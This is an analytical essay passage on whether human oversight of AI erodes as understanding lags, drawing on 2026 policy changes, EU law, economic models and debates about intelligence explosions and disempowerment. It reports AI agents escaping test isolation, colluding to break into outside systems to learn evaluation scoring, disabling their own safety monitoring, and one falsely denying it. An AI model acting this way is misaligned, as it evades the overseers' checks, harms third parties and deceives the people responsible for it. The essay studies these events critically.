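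### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic's February revision of its safety policy is the best-documented case of a company loosening its own rules. The old policy committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research group GovAI, that the new policy drops that commitment. Security strong enough to stop a government from stealing a model's weights is now only a recommendation to the whole industry.

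Anthropic also removed a threshold for AI that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Once AI reached that threshold, Anthropic would have had to make a written case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The remaining threshold is for AI that could fit two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

The company kept every existing safeguard and added two disclosures. One is a public list of non-binding safety goals. The other is a report every three to six months on the overall risk from its models, including some it uses only internally.

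Anthropic gave three reasons for the revision. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Governments had turned towards competitiveness and economic growth. And the strictest safeguards were very hard for one company to provide alone. Researchers at RAND, an American think tank, had described the highest level of security as "currently not possible".

Of Anthropic's reasons for the revision, only the trouble with tests concerns whether people can understand AI. Even if a perfect test had shown that a new model had crossed the threshold, the highest level of security would still have been out of reach, and Anthropic would still have believed that pausing alone would let less careful rivals take the lead. It would probably have dropped the promise anyway, so most of the revision was not singularity drift.

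But the poor tests may have contributed indirectly. Anthropic had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade governments and other companies to act. Its own uncertainty weakened its case. With clearer tests, it might have won more support, and the whole industry might have been able to adopt some safeguards that are too hard for one company.

Williams and Freund point out that the old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. This incentive matters much less when a test gives a clear result than when the result is ambiguous and the company has some choice about what to conclude.

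The old promise was also weaker than it looked, because a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors did not have similar ones. Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but came to think that honesty was better than a promise the company wouldn't keep. They still worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the disclosures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, less than five months after version 3.0, so anyone who wants to hold the company to its policy has to check regularly for changes.

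### A legal duty to oversee

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output), overrule the system and stop it. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two qualified people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for policing and border control.

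None of this applies yet. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Legislators blamed delays in writing technical standards and in setting up national authorities. They did not cite the difficulty of understanding AI, but it may have contributed, because writing a standard for effective oversight requires deciding what counts as effective.

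The same law softened a rule about understanding AI. Companies that provide or use AI used to have to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff knew enough about it. Now they must take measures to support their staff's learning, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Legislators wanted to reduce the financial burden on businesses, especially small ones. This reverses the order in the drift argument, where rules weaken after people lose understanding, because here some understanding may be lost as a result of the weaker rule.

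The policy scholar Ben Green doubts that duties like Article 14 work even when they apply. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 policies and concluded that people cannot provide the oversight these policies require. Green argued that the policies can also do harm. An agency can defend an otherwise indefensible algorithm by pointing to the person who signs off its decisions, and can blame that person when something goes wrong. Green proposes requiring agencies to show in advance that using the algorithm is appropriate and that evidence supports the proposed form of oversight. The public would then review and approve the plan.

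*Automation bias in the AI Act* also faults the Act, arguing that its focus on providers does not adequately address the design of systems and the settings in which people use them, both of which cause automation bias. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, Johannes Walter, of the German research institute ZEW, complains that too many people treat human oversight as a "panacea".

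Much of the evidence behind Green's argument concerns fairly simple tools, such as scores that estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It shows that a duty to oversee a system can be ineffective, but not that this happens because people don't understand the system. Article 14 at least recognises automation bias and requires a way to stop the system. Nobody will know whether these provisions make overseers check more carefully until companies have to comply.

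### Who knew about the incidents, and when

In 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into several outside systems. The dates on which people found out help to show which guardrails failed.

OpenAI had two warnings before the best-known case, the July attack on Hugging Face. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that in late May an internal team noticed models in testing were reaching the open internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

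After the attack, OpenAI investigated and asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials. Hugging Face had already cancelled them, which was how OpenAI learned that it was responsible for the attack, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026). OpenAI published a statement on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

Staff had understood enough to notice an escape in May and to trace an alert in June, but they misjudged how serious the problem was. A better understanding of the agents might have helped. So would a rule that any escape ends the test, which staff could apply without understanding the agents. OpenAI has since adopted a similar rule. It expects staff to pause the work if they cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert of the highest priority is false, so not understanding what an agent is doing is a reason to stop it.

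OpenAI had also focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, and did not monitor every run in which a model could use tools. Its internal models lacked some of the protections on its public ones. CyberScoop reports that running models with ChatGPT's public settings could make them more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. OpenAI could have monitored more runs and added those protections without understanding its agents any better.

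In August, OpenAI let three outside investigators work at its offices for a total of six days. Two came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with each other and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how OpenAI was scoring the evaluation. METR states that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

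In those six days, the investigators worked out a good deal about the agents' behaviour and motives, so people could understand much of what OpenAI had missed. Finding the cause is harder. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to examine whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour and whether a developer's planned remedies would address the cause. A full investigation could take weeks or months. OpenAI did report that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment.

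*Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) gives a more exact timeline of a smaller incident in Australia, based largely on government emails and text messages. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and took some non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. The company had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs.

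On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for security tip-offs from the public. Staff noticed the email the next afternoon and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office found out nine days after the email arrived.

That is 92 days from the breach to the news reaching the prime minister's office. For up to 54 of them, OpenAI may not have known about the breach. For at least 29 more, it knew but had not told the Australians. The news then took nine days to pass through the government. *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (Kobie, 2026) reports the prime minister's complaint about OpenAI's delay. Only the first 54 days could be due to a comprehension gap, and a search through billions of runs sounds more like a problem of volume. People could have shortened the other 38 days by passing on what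 they knew sooner.

More cases came to light once people looked for them. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testing partners had seen models go beyond the intended limits of their tests. In September it published six more incidents, the first under a new disclosure framework, according to *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026). It disclosed another four in October. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) notes that the company rated two of these as "critical" but had not discovered or disclosed them until months after they happened. *Frontier AI 'Incidents' go from a Trickle to a Flood* (Parekh, 2026) cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes. The count may be rising because agents are behaving worse or because people are finding more of the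 incidents that occur.

A case from late October fits the drift argument better. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) describes two occasions when agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied it. OpenAI found out, but said it had no satisfying explanation. A company that cannot explain a failure will find it hard to know whether a remedy will work.

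### Rules that held or grew

Some safeguards worked. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The results were clear enough for OpenAI to act on them despite the commercial cost. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

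On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research continues during the delay, which the AI Futures Project estimated would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into AI capabilities, which leaves some time to examine the model before it helps build its successor.

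Both companies have also given outsiders more access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in METR's reports but cannot veto the reports. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) describes agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. The evaluators publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. This is much more access than the earlier arrangement of three people for six days, and it could reduce the comprehension gap between the companies and everyone else.

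Governments have acted too, though much of what they have done is voluntary or not yet law.

| Guardrail | Status in early December 2026 | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Shelved models, training delays and waiting periods | Voluntary | The company that adopted them |
| Embedded assessors | Voluntary agreements | The companies and assessors, within the terms they agreed |
| White House accord | Voluntary, with deadlines on 31 December and 31 January | Nobody, unless a law or contract adds a penalty |
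| EU powers over general-purpose models | Binding, and in force since 2 August | The European Commission |
| Three proposals in the US Congress | Not law | A new regulator in the Commerce Department, if one passes |

The White House accord dates from September. Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies may hire auditors before there are agreed standards to audit against.

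The European Commission has the strongest powers. Since August it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale, and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). The July law that delayed Article 14 also sets out how the Commission's AI Office can demand information and inspect premises when it supervises AI systems. The law calls for enough permanent staff with technical expertise. Without them, the office could not judge the company records it obtained.

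Reuters reported in December, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI. But The Next Web notes that the EU's reporting rules may not cover the internal model that carried out most of the Hugging Face attack. Legislators could close that gap by widening the law's scope, without learning anything new about how the model works.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the news site Transformer, compares three bills in Congress. All three would set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

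These responses are evidence against a simple version of the fourth premise, since people reacted to systems they did not fully understand by checking them more. But most followed incidents that had embarrassed a company or a government, so they are weaker evidence of what happens when a failure stays hidden. A company can also withdraw a voluntary safeguard as easily as it adopted it.

### Pressure as a rival explanation

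Rules can weaken even when everyone understands what they are for. In 1995 the US Congress repealed the national speed limit, and many states let people drive faster, although people understood cars as well as before. Perhaps AI rules likewise weaken because companies want to make money and governments want their companies to win.

If pressure is the main cause, we should expect companies and governments to weaken the rules that burden them most, however well they understand the AI. The drift argument, which blames the comprehension gap, instead predicts that they will weaken rules whose effects they can no longer judge, even those that impose little burden. So far, the evidence mostly favours pressure. Anthropic dropped a promise that would have been very expensive to keep, and European legislators reduced burdens on business. When uncertainty arose over safeguards that companies could afford,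 the companies tightened them.

However, a company's stated reasons are imperfect evidence. It might blame its rivals rather than admit that it cannot judge its own models, or cite scientific uncertainty to excuse a commercial choice.

The two causes can also work together. Suppose a dangerous model would cost its developer £1 billion in damages, and a safeguard would prevent the harm completely. If tests prove that the model is dangerous, the safeguard is worth buying for anything below £1 billion. If they show a 50 per cent chance that it is dangerous, the limit falls to £500 million. A £700 million safeguard would therefore be worth buying with good tests but not with ambiguous ones. If a law raised the damages to £3 billion, it would be worth buying even with the ambiguous tests, because the expected loss would be £1.5 billion. A gap in understanding can therefore be more dangerous when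 liability is weak, and stronger liability can sometimes make up for it.

California is trying to use liability this way. In November the state sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*Los Angeles Times*, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). A court can consider what the company knew in May and June without first explaining everything its agents did.

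The calculation also assumes that the developer estimates the danger honestly. A company that would profit from a low estimate can choose one more easily when its tests are ambiguous, and outsiders without access to the model will struggle to prove the estimate wrong. In such cases, the comprehension gap gives a company under pressure the opportunity to weaken a rule.

Evidence for singularity drift would be clearer if a company had abandoned a safeguard that took little money or effort to keep, because nobody could tell any longer whether it was necessary. There is no obvious example from 2025 or 2026. One possible example is Anthropic's February policy, which dropped nuclear and radiological risks and references to cyber operations. The policy gave no reason, and Williams and Freund guess that the company had come to think these risks were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Less than six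 months later, OpenAI could not rule out that one of its models had reached its Critical level in cybersecurity.

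## Whether the loss of control feeds on itself

The last premise of the drift argument is that each loss of control makes the next one more likely and harder to reverse. In its strongest form, this means that one weakened check leads to another until none is left. The safeguards that companies and governments added in 2026 are some evidence against the premise.

How far control weakens depends on how strongly one loss leads to the next. Suppose each loss causes, on average, *g* further losses of the same size. A single loss then leads to 1 + *g* + *g*² + … losses in total, including the first. If *g* is 0.5, the total levels off at 2, and if *g* is 0.9, it levels off at 10. If *g* is 1 or more, the total has no limit, and control keeps weakening until somebody intervenes.

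Nobody has measured g for the oversight of AI. A steady decline in oversight doesn't show that g is high, because an outside cause can keep doing damage. If a company cuts its review staff every year to save money, its checks will get worse every year even if no cut leads to the next.

### An economic model of oversight

The most explicit model of the process comes from three economists, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. They start from the idea that AI makes work cheaper much faster than anyone can make checking cheaper. They call the difference the measurability gap:

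Δm = m_A − m_H

m_A is the share of tasks that AI agents can do more cheaply than a person, and m_H is the share whose results people can afford to check. If m_A is 70 per cent and m_H is 40 per cent, the gap (m_A − m_H) is 0.3.

The measurability gap differs from the comprehension gap. An engineer may be able to understand every line of a huge program but have no time to read them all, which widens only the measurability gap. Catalini and colleagues also accept that people can safely use an agent they don't understand, provided they can verify what it produces.

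They then define alignment, τ, as a number from 0 to 1 for how closely the agents' work matches what people intended. It changes at the rate

dτ/dt = (1 − τ)T − ητΔm

T is the share of people's time spent steering and checking agents. The first term is repair, which slows as alignment approaches 1 because less is left to fix. The second term is drift, which grows with the measurability gap and the drift sensitivity, η. Drift sensitivity is how readily agents depart from people's intentions when nobody can check them. A negative measurability gap counts as zero.

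If nothing else changes, alignment settles where repair and drift balance:

τ* = T / (T + ηΔm)

The figures below are illustrative, since Catalini and colleagues did not estimate any of these quantities from data.

| Time spent steering and checking (T) | Measurability gap (Δm) | Drift sensitivity (η) | Where alignment settles (τ*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
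| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 |

When the gap doubles, people have to spend twice as much time on oversight to keep alignment at the same level, unless developers halve the drift sensitivity. If oversight stops altogether, alignment in the last example halves about every 3.5 units of time.

In this equation, alignment settles at a stable level for any given gap and recovers if people go back to checking. Losses can therefore feed on themselves only if something keeps widening the gap.

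### What widens the gap

Catalini and colleagues think automation widens the gap partly by depriving people of practice. They take the cost of checking a task to be

wage × delay before an error shows ÷ experience

People gain experience from routine work and simulated practice, and it fades at a steady rate. Suppose they spend half their time on routine work and lose 10 per cent of their experience per unit of time. Their experience then settles at 0.5 ÷ 0.1 = 5. If AI cuts routine work to 20 per cent of their time, experience falls to 2, and checking costs two and a half times as much at the same wage. Spending another 30 per cent of their time on simulated practice would bring experience back to 5.

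Evidence that programmers learn less when AI writes their code fits this part of the model, but evidence that experts lose existing skills is more mixed.

Experts may also hasten their own replacement by correcting AI's work. When a lawyer corrects an AI-drafted contract, the correction can become training data that helps AI do the same work later without the lawyer. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Codifier's Curse".

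They describe human oversight as dynamically unstable, but their core model contains a chain of causes rather than a loop. Growing computing power, which they take as given, lets agents do more tasks. People then get less practice, checking becomes more expensive, and alignment falls. Worse alignment does not cause more automation in the core equations, which also leave out the effect of experts' corrections on training. In the model, one outside cause could therefore keep weakening control even if g were zero. The model also allows recovery, since people who resume practising regain half of their lost experience in about seven units of time.

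Using AI to check AI looks more like a real feedback loop. AI checking is cheap, so the measured gap shrinks, but the checker may have the same blind spots as the system it checks. Catalini and colleagues represent this risk by multiplying the drift sensitivity by a penalty. Suppose AI checkers reduce the gap in the second row of the table from 0.4 to 0.1, and the penalty is 5. Alignment falls from 0.33 to 0.29, although the company's figures show that it is checking far more work. Managers who trust those figures might then cut the remaining human reviewers. The size of the penalty is an assumption, though, and in some debate experiments AI critics made weaker judges more accurate.

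The gap itself can also mislead. If AI can do half of all tasks and people can check only the other half, the gap is zero but nobody is checking any of the AI's work. Catalini and colleagues recognise this, and measure the resulting hidden harm as

(1 − τ)(1 − s)L

where s is the share of agents' work that people can verify and L is the amount of work agents do. With τ and s both at 0.5, a regulator who would tolerate 100 units of hidden harm could allow 400 units of work. If better checking raised s to 0.75, the limit would rise to 800.

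A cap of this kind is one of their remedies. They also want strict liability and compulsory insurance, so that companies have a reason to pay for checking, and monitoring tools that reveal errors sooner. Safety research could reduce drift sensitivity, and simulated practice could keep human reviewers skilled. Simulation has limits, however, because if engineers can simulate a task perfectly, they can probably automate it too.

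### When institutions stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop that affects much more than the checking of AI. It argues that institutions have served people fairly well because they needed people, and that this protection will weaken as AI replaces human work, even if no AI system seeks power or disobeys anyone.

Companies need people as both workers and customers. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income has gone to labour for more than a century, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent of GDP. If AI does the work, less money reaches households, and companies have less reason to make what households want.

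Governments need people too, to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies. A ruler who orders soldiers to fire on a crowd has to worry that they will refuse. Autonomous weapons would remove that worry. Kulveit and colleagues point to states funded by oil revenue, which depend less on taxing their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them.

Culture is a less obvious case. Ideas have needed human minds to spread, so an ideology that ruined its followers would eventually have none left. AI systems that produce and pass on ideas among themselves would remove that limit.

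These institutions normally restrain one another, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that the same connections can also spread the damage. A company that profits from replacing workers can use the money to lobby against rules on AI and to advertise AI's benefits. Attempts to repair one institution can also put more strain on another. If the government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, it prevents poverty but makes citizens dependent on a state that no longer depends on them. If it regulates what AI may say to citizens in order to protect them from manipulation, it gains more control over what voters hear.

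In this account, g is clearly above zero, because people who lose economic power have less political power to get it back. The decline could be hard to notice, since the economy might be growing quickly and public services improving. It could also become sudden. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* describes small disruptions that weaken a society's resilience until one critical event causes a catastrophe.

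It is less clear whether g is close to 1. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so dependence on taxpayers can't be the only thing that keeps a government responsive. Retired people do little paid work, but governments look after them rather well because they vote. Connections between institutions can spread repairs as well as damage. Kulveit and colleagues cite the tobacco industry, which spent decades influencing governments and public attitudes. Governments later restricted its advertising and taxed its products heavily, and smoking declined.

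These examples depend on people being able to use the vote effectively, which a comprehension gap could make harder. Kulveit and colleagues imagine laws so complicated that citizens need AI to interpret them, and officials who cannot review a decision without more AI. Singularity drift could speed up gradual disempowerment in this way, though people could also lose influence without it.

In *Instrumental succession*, Estep (2026) gives another reason why the people in charge of AI might hand over control themselves. Theorists have long worried that an AI system would protect itself, acquire resources and improve its abilities because doing so helps with almost any goal. Estep points out that AI companies already do all of this for their systems, for ordinary commercial reasons, and increasingly delegate the work to the systems. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the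 code Anthropic added to its own software, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025.

That figure measures who writes the code, not who decides what to build. Estep says the engineers still direct and review the work but expects meaningful oversight to become difficult once AI outperforms them at reviewing. Estep's unusual remedy includes planning for people to merge with AI and avoiding unnecessary technical barriers to AI's growth. Avoiding those barriers would remove some of the guardrails that other writers want to strengthen.

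### AI that helps build its successor

If AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems (recursive self-improvement), every part of this process could speed up. In the economic model, agents could do more tasks each year while people had about the same amount of time to check them.

The philosopher Toby Ord lists several dangers in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). AI might speed up work on its own capabilities more than it speeds up safety research or public debate. Larger jumps between models would give people less chance to learn from the mistakes of moderately powerful ones. A single misaligned system could also deliberately corrupt all its successors, so one failure of oversight would lead to many.

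Anthropic is giving AI a growing share of this work. In a statement that Estep quotes, the company said AI could not yet design and develop its own successor without people and might never do so, but that this "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for".

The last steps towards agents doing research without people could be quick, because a project consists of many tasks and improvements on each task compound. If a project needs five tasks in a row and success on each is independent, agents that complete half of such tasks unaided would finish about 3 per cent of projects. Agents that complete 90 per cent of the tasks would finish about 59 per cent.

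In September 2026, OpenAI described how it was using AI to speed up its own AI research. At the same time, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for mandatory safety rules and for AI companies to slow down voluntarily (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

Forecasts of how soon AI will change society vary widely. Catalini and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that it would transform the global economy within 12 to 24 months. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 gave a 50 per cent chance that people would go extinct by gradually ceding control of the Earth to AI, and placed most of that probability between 2030 and 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor, who see AI as a normal technology, expect the transformation to take decades.

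These forecasts concern different things, but the gap between two years and several decades is large enough to affect the drift argument. Institutions can train new inspectors and replace bad laws in twenty years, but in one year they mostly have to use what they already have.

### How explosive the growth could be

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that supporters of the intelligence explosion hypothesis have not provided enough evidence for such a bold claim. Good ideas tend to get harder to find. For example, doubling the number of components on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. One slow step can hold up a whole process. Computing also runs into physical limits, and in many fields modest gains in performance have required enormous increases in computing power.

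Ord's mathematics helps show what this disagreement depends on. Let A stand for the efficiency of AI software. More efficient software lets a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, so if AI can do the research as well as people, A grows at a rate proportional to

A^(1 + λ − β)

λ is how much extra researchers help. It would be 1 if twice as many did twice as much, but it is lower in practice because they duplicate one another's work. β is how quickly ideas get harder to find. If λ is larger than β, each improvement speeds up later ones by more than the growing difficulty slows them down, and growth accelerates. Thorstad's objection about ideas amounts to saying that β is probably too large for this. The AI breakthroughs of 2026 make it harder to argue that AI cannot contribute good ideas, but they do not reveal whether λ is larger than β in AI research.

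In this simple equation, accelerating growth reaches infinity at a definite date, which is what "singularity" means in mathematics. Ord calls this singular growth and shows that it is much harder to achieve once we account for the time each round of improvement takes. An AI system has to design, train and test its successor before the successor can improve anything. If this always takes at least some fixed minimum time, only finitely many generations can occur before any given date, so growth cannot become infinite by then, however much each generation adds.

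Ord illustrates singular growth with a model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose AI runs the research that doubles computing speed, and each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes two years, the second takes one year and the third six months, so infinitely many doublings fit within four years. But if factories need at least three months to make new chips, no doubling can take less time than that. Speed would then settle into doubling every three months, which multiplies it by 16 each year. That is not a singularity, though it would still worry most regulators.

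Ord similarly argues that even if AI made research ten times faster without accelerating it any further, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace. The premise that losses build on each other requires AI to change faster than people can repair their oversight of it, but it doesn't require infinite or even accelerating growth.

Bottlenecks are a better objection because they could slow AI down to a speed that people can manage. The technology writer Ramez Naam made this case in 2014 in *The Singularity Is Further Than It Appears*. He pointed out that companies such as Intel already have thousands of clever people using powerful computers to design better ones, and this has produced steady progress without an explosion.

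The work that AI can't do may limit progress more than the work it can do speeds it up. If AI does a fraction f of research s times faster and people do the rest at their old speed, research as a whole speeds up by

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If AI does 80 per cent of the work 10 times faster than people, research as a whole goes 3.6 times faster. If AI does its share 100 times faster, research goes 4.8 times faster. The limit is 5, however fast the AI is, because people still do a fifth of the work at their usual speed. Doing that work also gives them regular opportunities to notice what is going wrong.

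This is why Arvind Narayanan, who thinks people's work between tasks helps keep them in charge, made an exception in September 2026 for AI that improves itself in a closed loop. If AI did all the research 100 times faster, the whole process would go 100 times faster instead of 4.8 times. The company would gain most of the speed by removing the last people, who are also best placed to object. Other bottlenecks, such as chip supplies and slow experiments, would remain and might limit the speed of a closed loop, but they can't replace people who could notice that a model has started to deceive its developers.

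### Why people might resist

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment leave out how people respond. Jedlička argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes risks worse but ignore feedback that would limit them, which comes from societies interpreting what is happening to them and from people organising when they feel threatened.

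Workers have resisted new technology many times. English textile workers broke machinery in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. In 2023, Hollywood writers went on strike partly to win limits on the use of AI. Jedlička thinks resistance to AI could be stronger than earlier resistance because many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled and better placed to organise.

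Jedlička expects people whose livelihoods depend on AI and people it has pushed aside to form opposing blocs. Countries would probably also respond differently. The European Union regulates AI more strictly than the United States does, and China's government tightly controls its companies. This makes a single worldwide loss of control less likely, although competition between countries might still weaken the stricter rules.

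People may suddenly change society because they expect a technological singularity, before one arrives. Jedlička calls this a "social singularity". If people believed a prediction that they would lose control of AI, for example, they might stop its development and so keep the prediction from coming true.

This is a strong argument against treating the decline as inevitable, and it gives a reason to think g could be negative at times, with one loss provoking people to gain more control than they had before. But Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and a failed revolt can also strengthen the existing order. People also mostly resist harms they can see, such as losing a job to a machine, and are unlikely to protest because a safety test has become 20 per cent less informative.

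Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI to make protest less effective, since governments could use it to predict unrest and stop it early. But that doesn't explain why voters wouldn't object much sooner, while governments still need them.

### Whether correction would come in time

Visible accidents are another reason to expect people to recover control, as the responses to the AI break-ins of 2026 suggest. Makrehchi (2025) argues in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* that no past technology has been a true singularity. Printing, industrial machinery and nuclear weapons were very disruptive, but people developed new rules and institutions to govern them.

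In medicine, a failure of oversight has led to stronger oversight, the opposite of what the drift argument predicts. Catalini and colleagues mention thalidomide, a sedative that went on sale in the 1950s before anyone had properly checked its long-term effects. The United States passed a much stricter drug law and other countries tightened their rules, but only after the drug had caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies.

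The correction worked because the harm was unmistakable, doctors could trace it to one drug, and governments could take that drug off the market. Jedlička argues for the power of resistance but points out that some risks become clear only once a technology is deeply entrenched. By the time people understood what fossil fuels were doing to the climate, whole economies depended on them. Jedlička also warns against survivorship bias, since only societies that survived their earlier mistakes can look back and take comfort from that history.

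Dependence can make a loss of control hard to reverse even if everyone sees it. Suppose a hospital's AI system causes £5 million of harm a year, and going back to human staff during the system's first year would cost £2 million. The hospital should switch back at once. If it keeps the system for ten years and loses its trained staff, switching back might cost £50 million. Living with the harm for several more years could then look cheaper than switching back. A comprehension gap makes this more likely because it delays the discovery of the harm while dependence grows.

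The argument that people will lose control permanently is strongest where harm is slow to appear and people can no longer do the work that AI does. It is much weaker for systems whose failures are obvious and that people can replace. Both kinds of system exist, so evidence about particular uses may be more useful than evidence about AI in general.

### Tests that could settle it

Makrehchi proposes five tests of whether AI is still developing like an ordinary technology. The most relevant, governance tractability, is whether audits, adversarial testing and incident reports reliably reduce harm. If they do, people can still govern AI, but if harm grows faster than oversight, people may be losing that ability.

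The number of reported incidents is a poor measure of lost control, because it also rises when people look harder. Organisations could get better evidence by planting faults for reviewers to find and by recording how long real failures go unnoticed. They could also check whether a remedy stops the same kind of failure from happening again.

Makrehchi's other tests are whether AI systems substantially improve themselves without human oversight, whether simple trends still predict their performance, whether computing power and data still limit them, and whether schools, labour markets and laws adapt within years. The share of Anthropic's code that Claude writes shows partial progress towards self-improvement, but engineers still direct and review the work.

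Ord suggests that governments require leading companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training. Growth rates alone wouldn't be enough, because Ord shows that a capability's growth rate can keep rising, say from 10 per cent one month to 20 the next and 30 the month after, without leading to a singularity. Kulveit and colleagues would track people's influence more broadly, through measures such as how many major company decisions AI makes, how much money it spends without supervision and how complicated laws have become.

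| What to measure | Evidence that losses build on each other | Evidence that people can recover control |
|---|---|---|
| Share of planted faults that reviewers find | It falls with each new generation of AI, despite more training | It recovers when reviewers get better tools or practice |
| Time before anyone notices a failure | It grows as organisations rely more on AI | It shrinks after each investigation |
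| Time needed to build a new model | It falls well below the time needed to examine one | Companies wait until the examination is finished |
| Ability to work without AI for a week | Each drill goes worse than the last | Staff keep up the work, or relearn it quickly |

A drill of this kind would test directly whether people can still take back control. Hospitals already practise for computer failures, and companies that use AI agents could do the same.

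None of these measurements would distinguish feedback from a steady outside pressure, such as competition. To separate the two, researchers could compare organisations that lost human reviewers for an unrelated reason, such as a hiring freeze, with similar organisations that kept theirs. If the first group lost 10 per cent of its reviewers in the freeze and then cut 5 per cent more than the second group over the following year, g would be about 0.5 for that kind of loss. If the first group hired its reviewers back as soon as the freeze ended, g would be close to zero.
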